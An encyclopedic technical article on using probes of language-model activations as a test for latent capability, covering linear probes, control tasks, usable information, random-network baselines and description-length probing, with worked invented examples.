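# Decodability from internal activations as a criterion for latent capability in language models

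## What the criterion says and what it is meant to settle

Decodability from internal activations is a proposed test for latent capability in language models, meaning knowledge or skill that a model has but does not show in its answers. Activations, also called hidden states, are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it turns a question into a reply. Under this criterion, a model has the knowledge if a simple classifier can recover the right answer from its activations even though its reply is wrong. The larger hope is that whatever a classifier can recover from a pretrained model indicates what later training could bring out.

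In an invented example, a researcher asks a small model whether each of 1,000 European towns lies north of Paris, phrasing the question four ways for each town. Half the towns do. The model answers "Yes" to nearly all 4,000 questions and scores 51%. She then records the layer 14 activations at the last token of each question, trains a classifier on the activations from three of the phrasings, and tests it on the fourth. The classifier gets 92% right. By the criterion, the model knows which towns lie north of Paris but fails to say so. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how she ran the test.

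### From text to activations to an answer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. It then revises the vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, attention carries material from earlier positions to the current one, which is how the vector at the question mark comes to depend on "Turin". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then transforms each position's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out normalisation, as

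h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) the vector after that layer's attention step. Both parts add to what was already there, so material from an early layer can persist to the end. After the last layer the model multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary. Each token thereby gets a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The reply begins with whichever token the decoding rule picks.

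Training sets the weights, the numbers inside all these matrices. Pretraining adjusts all of them on up to trillions of tokens of text so that the model predicts the next token well. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but uses demonstration answers, raising their log-probability. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning with fewer adjustable numbers. It freezes the pretrained matrices and, for some of them, learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

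Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and the update shifts probability towards the better ones, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the ideal result of that trade-off:

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

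Here p₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer with probability 0.001 and a wrong one otherwise, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of the right answer then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model gives it about 96% of the time. So a very large jump in test score need not involve anything new, although an answer that started at probability zero would have stayed at zero.

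### How a probe works

A readout is any procedure that takes activations as input and returns a prediction. The usual one is the linear probe, which for a yes-no question computes

p(yes) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the activation vector, w a list of weights of the same length, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With more classes, w becomes a matrix and softmax replaces σ. The researcher fits w and b to labelled activations by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, and leaves the model itself frozen. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out, this is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Then she measures accuracy on examples that she kept out of the fitting.

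### The criterion in full

By this criterion, a capability is latent in a model when the model does not express it but it is decodable from the model's activations. A capability is not expressed if it does not appear in the output. It is decodable if some readout trained on labelled activations beats a baseline by a set threshold on a held-out test. The criterion requires a statement of the prompt and decoding rule used to produce the output, the family of readouts, the training set, the layer and token position of the activations, the baseline, the threshold and the type of held-out test.

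Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is not well defined until one specifies the model, the location, the feature and the evaluation data. On their definition, a model linearly represents a feature if there exist some W and b for which the expected error of W·h + b is below a chosen tolerance. A probe that succeeds on a fair test shows that such a W and b exist, but a probe that fails does not show that they don't, because it may only have had too little data. Barez and colleagues accordingly list "the property is absent" among the conclusions not to draw from low probe accuracy.

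The researcher tested the probe on a new phrasing but on the same towns she had trained it on. If her activations have 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe could memorize the answers for all 1,000 towns, using anything in the activations that identifies each town. She therefore trains a new probe on 800 towns and tests it on the other 200. Accuracy drops to 57%, below the 75% threshold, so the verdict changes from "latent" to "not shown", even though the model, layer and questions are the same.

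This also happens in real experiments. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes tests on models fine-tuned to avoid saying a secret word. Probes on their activations found a highly reliable signature of the word, but the training and test folds both contained examples from the same fine-tuned models. The paper concedes that the probes alone therefore do not establish that the word is decodable independently of the particular model.

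The other settings matter as much:

- Token position. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) probes a model that does its intermediate reasoning in six learned vectors instead of words. One variable of a two-step arithmetic task is largely undecodable at those six positions and strongly decodable at the position right after them.
- The wording of the labels. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white piece" reached 62–75%, and probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.
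- The baseline. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% after some random layers. A 98% accurate probe on that network is no evidence of anything learned.
- The threshold. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) asks that the right token be among a probe's top ten guesses at least 10% of the time, and that this rate exceed the rate on a control task by at least five points. Without the control condition, one task about the colours of objects would have counted as decodable in all six models, falsely.

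### Four claims that people run together

The claim that a capability is "in there somewhere" can mean that a model's activations contain the relevant information, that a simple readout can recover that information, that the model uses it, or that fine-tuning can elicit the capability.

The claim that the activations contain the information is very weak. Anyone with a map can answer the question from the word "Turin", so a layer that preserves the word preserves the answer, in the information theorist's sense. Alain and Bengio invoke the data processing inequality, which implies that a later layer never carries more information about the input than an earlier one. They illustrate the difference between information and usable form with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help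 someone standing in the savannah. An unrestricted readout would find nearly everything, so the criterion has to name a family of readouts. The claim that a simple member of that family can recover the information is a claim about form, and it is the only one of the four claims that a probe tests.

A model uses a piece of information if changing that information in its activations changes its output accordingly. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing components that only the probe relied on flipped the model's true-or-false answers much less often than removing components that both the probe and the model relied on.

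Unlocking is a prediction about a different model, the fine-tuned one. It means that this model expresses the capability after training that was too small, or too uninformative, to have taught it from scratch. Suppose a short LoRA run on 800 towns leaves the model answering correctly about the other 200. The labels for Turin and Leipzig did not contain the latitude of Ghent, so the model must have had it already, unless it inferred the latitude from the Flemish-sounding name. This result is logically independent of the probe's, since fine-tuning might bring out a capability that no linear probe found, or fail to bring out one that a probe decodes easily.

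The word "capability" also blurs the distinction between encoding a variable and having a skill, and between having component skills and being able to combine them. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that, before Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has produced any of its reply, a linear probe can recover which outside capabilities the user's query calls for. A model can encode that variable and still be very bad at the task. Even having all the component skills may not be enough. In the synthetic tasks of *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), some small models that executed every component reliably did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce.

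Judging an answer is also easier than producing one. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge, uses a probe that estimates from the model's activations the probability that a candidate answer is correct. A model could pass this test for the right name and still almost never write that name when asked the question directly. This difference disappears for yes-no questions, which have only two candidate answers, so a result on them does not by itself carry over to open questions.

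### Why anyone wants such a criterion

The practical reason is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and nobody can recall it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a few fine-tuning examples can raise a model well above its advertised capabilities, and that such "capability overhangs" are poorly understood. Tests of the released model's output can miss these capabilities. Even without any training, results vary with the set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain agentic tasks, the elicitation method mattered more than the model version.

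The direct remedy is for developers to fine-tune the model themselves before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test with adversarial fine-tuning. The test also gives only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can elicit. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the report on gpt-oss, acknowledges that others might elicit more than its simple tools did, and nobody can try every combination of data, learning rate and training method. A probe needs only one pass over some labelled examples, so it would be a much easier test if it accurately predicted what fine-tuning can elicit.

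The theoretical reason concerns the pretraining ceiling, the supposed limit that pretraining sets on everything afterwards. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) claims that no amount of later training can elicit a capability that the model never acquired in pretraining. *LittleLearner* (2026) provides controlled evidence in that direction, using models whose pretraining data stopped at fifth-grade material. Larger size, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and examples in the prompt all improved the models within that material but did little beyond it, even when the fine-tuning data covered all grades. The researchers knew what was missing because they had filtered the corpus. For an ordinary model, "acquired in pretraining" needs a separate measure. If it just means "fine-tuning can bring it out", the ceiling is true by definition and predicts nothing.

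Current behaviour does not work as a measure of latent capability. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), pretrained models already score close to the best fine-tuned ones on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining compute predicted later potential more reliably than the pretrained model's own accuracy did. Decodability is attractive because it depends on neither the model's current output nor the results of later fine-tuning.

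Other definitions of latent capability rely on behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adding a vector to the activations) can elicit it, and absent if it takes explicit training. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. These definitions and the decodability criterion can give different results for the same model. If the town facts appeared in the model's output only after LoRA fine-tuning, they would be absent by the Master Key definition, no matter how accurately a probe had decoded them beforehand.

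### Where the idea came from

Researchers in language processing were training classifiers on network activations by 2015, mostly to look for features such as grammatical categories. Alain and Bengio described the method most plainly a year later, using image classifiers. They compared these trained classifiers, or probes, to thermometers placed throughout a network to take measurements without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell almost continuously with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio were measuring how a network arranges data for its final layer, and they made no claim about hidden abilities.

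*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) took that step, aiming to find what a model knows as distinct from what it outputs. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses no labels. It turns each question into two statements, one per answer, and looks for a linear probe that assigns them probabilities that add up to one but are not both one half. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method scored 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The criterion is meant to detect this kind of gap between a model's activations and its answers, though most of the other models were robust to the misleading prefix and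 showed no such gap.

The same experiments included an ordinary probe trained on labels. It averaged 83.7% accuracy, 16.5 points above the models' own answers, and Burns and colleagues treat its accuracy as a ceiling for their method. But the probe was trained on up to 600 questions per dataset, so some of that gap may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model knows.

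## Why a powerful enough readout finds every capability

The more powerful a probe is, the more of the answer it can supply itself. A probe of unlimited power recovers every answer that the question determines, from nearly any network, even an untrained one.

### The answer is already in the question

Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z the model's activations. The entropy H(Y) is Shannon's measure of how uncertain Y is, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes.

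1. The town fixes the answer, so Y = g(X) for some function g, and H(Y|X) = 0. Half the towns lie north of Paris, so H(Y) is one bit, and the question contains all of it. The definition charges nothing for computing g. It treats looking up a latitude and factorising a 600-digit number alike.
2. The model computes Z from X. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so no layer adds information about the answer.
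3. If different questions always produce different activations, Z also fixes X, and I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).
4. A function from Z to the right answer therefore exists: work out the question from the activations, then apply g.

Only step 3 depends on the network. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove it for standard transformers. They take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector, and gradient descent cannot create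 such a collision afterwards. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions.

The guarantee that different prompts produce different vectors does not cover models with quantised weights or activation functions with kinks. Finite precision also limits the guarantee. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, and specifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so some prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens must share a vector. The precision limit hardly matters for one-line questions.

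The inversion is also practical, at least when the activations at every position are available. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SipIt, that rebuilds the prompt from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the next activation vector. The prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as finding the input efficiently, since only one input fits the activations.

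Suppose a transformer with random weights is given the prompt "4,817 × 362 =". A readout that uses SipIt to recover the prompt from the activations and then passes it to a calculator returns 1,743,754, and it gets every other product right too. If the criterion allows any readout, multiplication is latent in this network, and so is every other task whose answer is determined by the prompt.

### What Pimentel and colleagues concluded

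Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to BERT, an early pretrained language model. They start from the idea that a probe estimates the mutual information between activations and a linguistic label, such as a word's part of speech. A probe's expected cross-entropy is never lower than the true H(Y|Z), so

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's cross-entropy).

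A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound on how much information the activations contain. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can build, however complex, which contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. But it also makes probing pointless. If every sentence has its own activations, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do, so we could learn only about the language from a perfect probe, not about BERT.

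A probe can still measure how easily a reader can extract the label from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and urge the field to define it, but they don't attempt a definition themselves. They note that the number of layers in the probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded domain if the layer is wide enough.

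Their experiments show how far real probes are from the ideal one. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vector determines the word, so its true information about part of speech cannot be lower than fastText's. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT still came out 0.13 bits lower in Turkish, out of a total of 3.03, and it beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. They attribute these impossible shortfalls to training the probes on finite data, so even with powerful probes, the estimates partly reflected how easy the information was to extract.

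### How much a linear probe can memorise

Linear probes look like a safe choice, but in thousands of dimensions they have a lot of room. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts the yes-no labellings that an affine classifier (w·h + b, with a cut at zero) can reproduce without error. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number is

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

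where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. "General position" means that the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane. In a plane, a straight line can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six.

With 4,096-dimensional activations, the classifier can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194. The fraction it can fit drops abruptly, from nearly all labellings at 7,500 points to practically none at 9,000. A perfect score on 4,000 training examples is therefore no evidence about the model, because the classifier would have fit random labels just as well.

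If the labels are coin flips, a probe's expected accuracy on held-out examples is 50%, however many labellings it could have fitted, because each new label is independent of everything the probe has fitted. On 200 new towns, chance would typically move the accuracy by about 3.5 points either way. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) contains a real case of fitting without generalising. With only its output matrix trained and all other weights random, a transformer doing modular addition correctly answered 47.9% of the training examples and 0.4% of the test examples. Training the input embeddings as well raised test accuracy to 100%, but that changes the activations, so it is more than a readout.

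Capacity can still inflate held-out scores if the training and test sets share items, as they did in the first test of the towns probe. Pimentel and colleagues describe the extreme case, a look-up table with no learned parameters, used as a probe for a task in which every word has one fixed, arbitrary label. It looks up each test word in the training set and guesses the most common label if the word is missing. It errs only when a word is new and the guess is wrong, so if 5% of the test words are new and the guess fails on 60% of those, it scores 97%.

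Using separate training and test items does not show that the model has a capability if the probe can learn the task from the input. Suppose the label is whether a number in the prompt is even, and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Even an untrained network gives the ten possible final digits different vectors. After training on only a few labeled examples of each final digit, the probe can classify numbers that were not in its training set, using a rule it learned from the labels.

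### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limits of the reader into the definition. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define

H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest value, over all f in V, of E[−log f[z](y)],

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

Here f[z](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the right answer y after reading z, and ∅ means the predictor gets no activations and can only guess from base rates. The usable information, or V-information, is how much the activations lower the average log loss of the best predictor in V. If guessing from base rates gives an average loss of one bit per question and the best linear probe lowers it to 0.4 bits, the usable information is 0.6 bits. If V contains every function, V-information is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with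 fixed Gaussian noise, it is R² (the share of variance that a linear regression explains) times the total variance of Y.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Suppose a and b are independent fair bits, and the answer y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on a and b can do no better than guess, so it has zero usable bits. If a layer then appends the product ab to the vector, the same kind of probe gets every case right, because y = a + b − 2ab, and it has one usable bit. The mutual information with y is one bit both before and after this layer. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as its plain text does, though a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text.

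The definition covers the whole distribution of questions, but a researcher has only a sample. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate made from a sample, and their bound grows with the complexity of V. Cover's count implies that a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero on 1,000 coin-flip labels, so an estimate from those same examples is close to a full bit even though the true value is zero.

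Usable information defines ease of extraction relative to a family of readers V, so "the model has the capability" becomes "readers in V can extract the capability". Every network has every capability that the prompt determines if V contains every function, and no network has any if V contains only constant guesses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes an intermediate case where activations encode a label in a highly nonlinear form, so they have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it for a simple reader. Whether the capability is latent then depends on V, so the choice of V has to be justified. Control tasks and similar checks can estimate how much a given family learns by itself, but they don't determine which family is right.

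One natural justification is that V should match how the model reads its own activations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) defends linear probes on these grounds. Attention and the final layer both read activations by multiplying them by fixed matrices, so any feature read this way must lie along directions that stay the same in every context, where a linear probe can find it.

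The argument assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, but every layer also contains an MLP, which reads activations nonlinearly. Saurez and colleagues themselves trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the usual linear output. It reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some other training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. A linear V can therefore miss information that the network uses. Lee and colleagues add that two influential theoretical accounts of linear structure describe only the last layer, so they don't justify linear probes in the middle layers.

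If the goal is to predict the results of fine-tuning, V, the family of allowed readouts, should match what fine-tuning can extract. That family is far larger than the family of linear readouts.

### What probes find in untrained networks

Whatever a probe decodes from an untrained network comes from the input, the architecture and the probe's training. Engineers have used fixed random networks with trained readouts for tasks such as speech recognition, an established technique called reservoir computing.

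Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers in language processing. Their probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted each word's part of speech or its supertag. A supertag is one of 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The full training set came from a corpus of about 50,000 sentences. The baseline gave each word its most frequent tag.

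| Accuracy of the best layer | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained network | 97.0% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| Untrained network | 93.8% | 79.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Most frequent tag | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

Training the network seems to matter little when the probe is trained on all the data, but with 1% of the data, the untrained network falls below the baseline while the trained one stays well above it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying neighbouring words from the activations and memorising which combinations go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to name the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks beat all the trained ones. The random weights had kept the input in a form that the probe could easily read, and 50,000 sentences were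 enough for it to memorise the tags for most combinations.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) made a similar comparison with a linear probe and a current image model, DINOv3. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Each scene has four people and two animals, and the horizontal position and depth of each figure give twelve numbers to decode. The model turns each scene into a summary vector of 768 numbers. The researchers fitted a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, on half the scenes and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with a randomly initialised model of the same architecture.

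With the penalty fixed at 1, the pretrained network gave an R² of 0.88 and the random one 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation within the training half raised the pretrained network's R² only to 0.91 but doubled the random one's to 0.66. Features from random weights vary much less, so the probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty lowers its R² more. The penalty is in effect part of V, and changing this setting, which many readers would skip over, shrinks the apparent contribution of pretraining from 0.55 to 0.25.

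In theory, the random network should catch up if it is wide enough. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of the classical result that a linear readout can recover any sufficiently smooth quantity from enough random features. The number of features that guarantees a given error grows in proportion to the number of quantities, and with the square of a measure of how irregular they are. In their simulation with two hidden quantities, an untrained network reached an R² near 1 at a width of about 100. On the cartoon scenes, 768 features were not enough, least of all for the small animals. With the fixed penalty, the random network scored 0.17 on the animals' positions and the pretrained one 0.87, and a clear gap remained after cross-validation. So pretraining added something that random features of this width lack.

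But the same regression reached 0.995 on the raw image, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A linear probe can learn position directly from the input, and does so slightly better than from DINOv3's activations.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. They recommend also regressing the activations on the positions, to measure how much of the activations' variance the positions explain. On the cartoon scenes this share was 0.18 for the pretrained network and 0.02 for the random one, a much clearer separation than the probe gave. This check does not always work. On dSprites, a standard set of images of single simple shapes, the random network scored 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09, because a random network's activations stay close to such simple images and so vary mostly with the shape's position and size.

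## How probe capacity is held in check

A probe's accuracy depends on both what the model computed and what the probe learned from its labels. To separate the two, researchers either restrict what the probe can learn or run the same probe again in a setting where the model can contribute little or nothing.

### Labels that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, add a second task that the model cannot have learned. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. For each word in the vocabulary they draw one tag at random, following the tags' frequencies in the corpus, and give the word that tag wherever it occurs. With invented draws for two short sentences, the control task looks like this:

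| Word | They | run | daily | The | run | was | long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | adverb | article | noun | verb | adjective |
| Control tag | adjective | preposition | noun | verb | preposition | noun | adverb |

A control task gives each word an arbitrary part-of-speech tag that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "run" might always be tagged as a preposition, whereas its real tag depends on the sentence. Nothing in the model's training text links "run" to prepositions, so a probe can get the control tags right only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

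Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained LSTM language model, using 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the ordinary linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the control tags. A probe that can memorise so many arbitrary tags could also have memorised the real ones, though these results don't prove that it did.

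A control task would have exposed the problem with the first test of the towns probe. The researcher could have flipped a coin for each town and trained the probe on the results. The probe might have scored close to 92% on the coin flips too, which would have put its selectivity near zero.

A control task does not detect a probe that learns a general rule from its labels. The probe that learned to tell even numbers from odd ones by their last digit is an example. The control task labels each number arbitrarily, so its labels follow no such rule. On new numbers, the probe would score about 50% on the control task and 100% on the real one. Its selectivity would be as high as possible, even on an untrained network.

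### Restricting the probe

The last two rows of the table show the effect of limiting rank. Hewitt and Liang wrote the linear probe's weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 10, and cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Accuracy on the real tags hardly changed, so most of the original capacity was unnecessary.

Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and smaller training sets also raised selectivity on this task, though only at some settings. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the large MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early made little difference for the tags.

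Reducing the dimension of the activations before fitting the probe also limits its capacity. If a researcher projects 4,096-dimensional activations onto 50 directions, then by Cover's formula an affine classifier can fit every labelling of at most 51 points in general position, and almost none of the labellings of 800 towns. She should choose the directions without looking at the test examples. Researchers usually choose the directions of greatest variance, which may leave out a feature that the model encodes weakly.

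Restricting a probe's capacity can hide real information. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe, a bilinear one, scored 89.0%. An MLP scored 92.3%, but it scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%. With stronger weight decay, the MLP's real accuracy fell to 90.5%, still above the bilinear probe's, and its selectivity rose to 6.2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear probe.

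Pimentel and colleagues object to using selectivity to choose a probe. They argue that memorisation is part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. They also criticise the control task for removing ambiguity, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same control tag.

The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. The large MLP mislabeled the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun much more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate cues for plurals and for names, and so misrepresented what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead because it makes fewer errors overall.

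For latent capability, the objection about memorisation is partly right, because facts that the model memorised in pretraining count as its knowledge. But selectivity penalises the probe's ability to memorise during its own training, which is not evidence of what the model knows. A researcher who picks the probe with the highest selectivity may well pick one too weak to read what the model encodes, so it is safer to report selectivity than to maximise it.

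### What the control score depends on

Control accuracy depends on the network being probed as well as on the probe's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared pretrained GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. The linear probe's accuracy on control tags fell from 48.8% on the pretrained network to 35.8% on the random one, and an MLP's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

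A third method trains up to 200 vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. Its control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. It had the lowest selectivity on the pretrained network, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it ranked best on how little each method learns by itself. With the random network, it scored 13.1% on the real tags, where always guessing the most frequent tag scores 12.6%. The linear probe scored 38.8% there and the MLP 47.9%.

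Control accuracy moves the other way in Hewitt and Liang's own figures. Their linear probe's control accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the linguistic task, is 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second and 75.7% on an untrained LSTM. But the untrained LSTM received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, whereas Li and colleagues randomised the whole of GPT-2. Both results make sense if control accuracy measures how easily a particular probe can recognise words from a particular set of activations. Hewitt and Liang use it in roughly this way when they compare layers. ELMo's second layer gives slightly lower accuracy on the linguistic task than the first but higher selectivity, and they take this to suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity.

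Selectivity also depends on the test set. A probe has to guess the control tag of any word missing from its training data, so a test set with more of these words gives a higher selectivity for the same probe. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report that an MLP reached 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on control tags, a selectivity of 33 points. Hewitt and Liang's best linear probe had the same selectivity, but the match means little because Starace and colleagues used a different model, a different corpus and 17 tags instead of 45.

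A control task can also target something other than words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, take activations from a model's written reasoning and copy them, one at a time, into a run in which the model must answer immediately. Their probe predicts from the activation whether the copy makes the answer correct. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. They use two controls:

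- The origin control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recovering the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer say which activations succeeded.

The probes are scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B reach 0.836, which is 0.221 above the origin control and 0.284 above the within-position control. On Qwen 2.5 7B they reach 0.796, which is 0.197 and 0.263 above the same controls. So position explains only a small part of the result, although on one task the Qwen probe scores slightly below its origin control. Shuffling the labels also breaks any link between them and the questions,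 so part of the gap over the within-position control may come from probes that detect easy questions.

### How many labels the probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after learning at very different speeds. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this difference into a score. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree on a probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one, where a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total, which Voita and Titov call the online codelength, is

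L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1.

Here K is the number of classes, the S blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

In an invented example, Alice sends yes-no labels for 800 towns, using activations from model A or from model B:

| Towns | Probe trained on | Bits per label, A | Cost, A | Bits per label, B | Cost, B |
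|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 towns | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 towns | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 towns | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Total | | | 290 | | 410 |

After training on 400 towns, the probes have the same loss, so their accuracies would probably be similar. The codelength is 120 bits greater for B because its probe needed more labels to reach that loss. Labels assigned by coin flip would take about one bit each to encode, or 800 bits in total, because the probe predicts each town's label before training on it.

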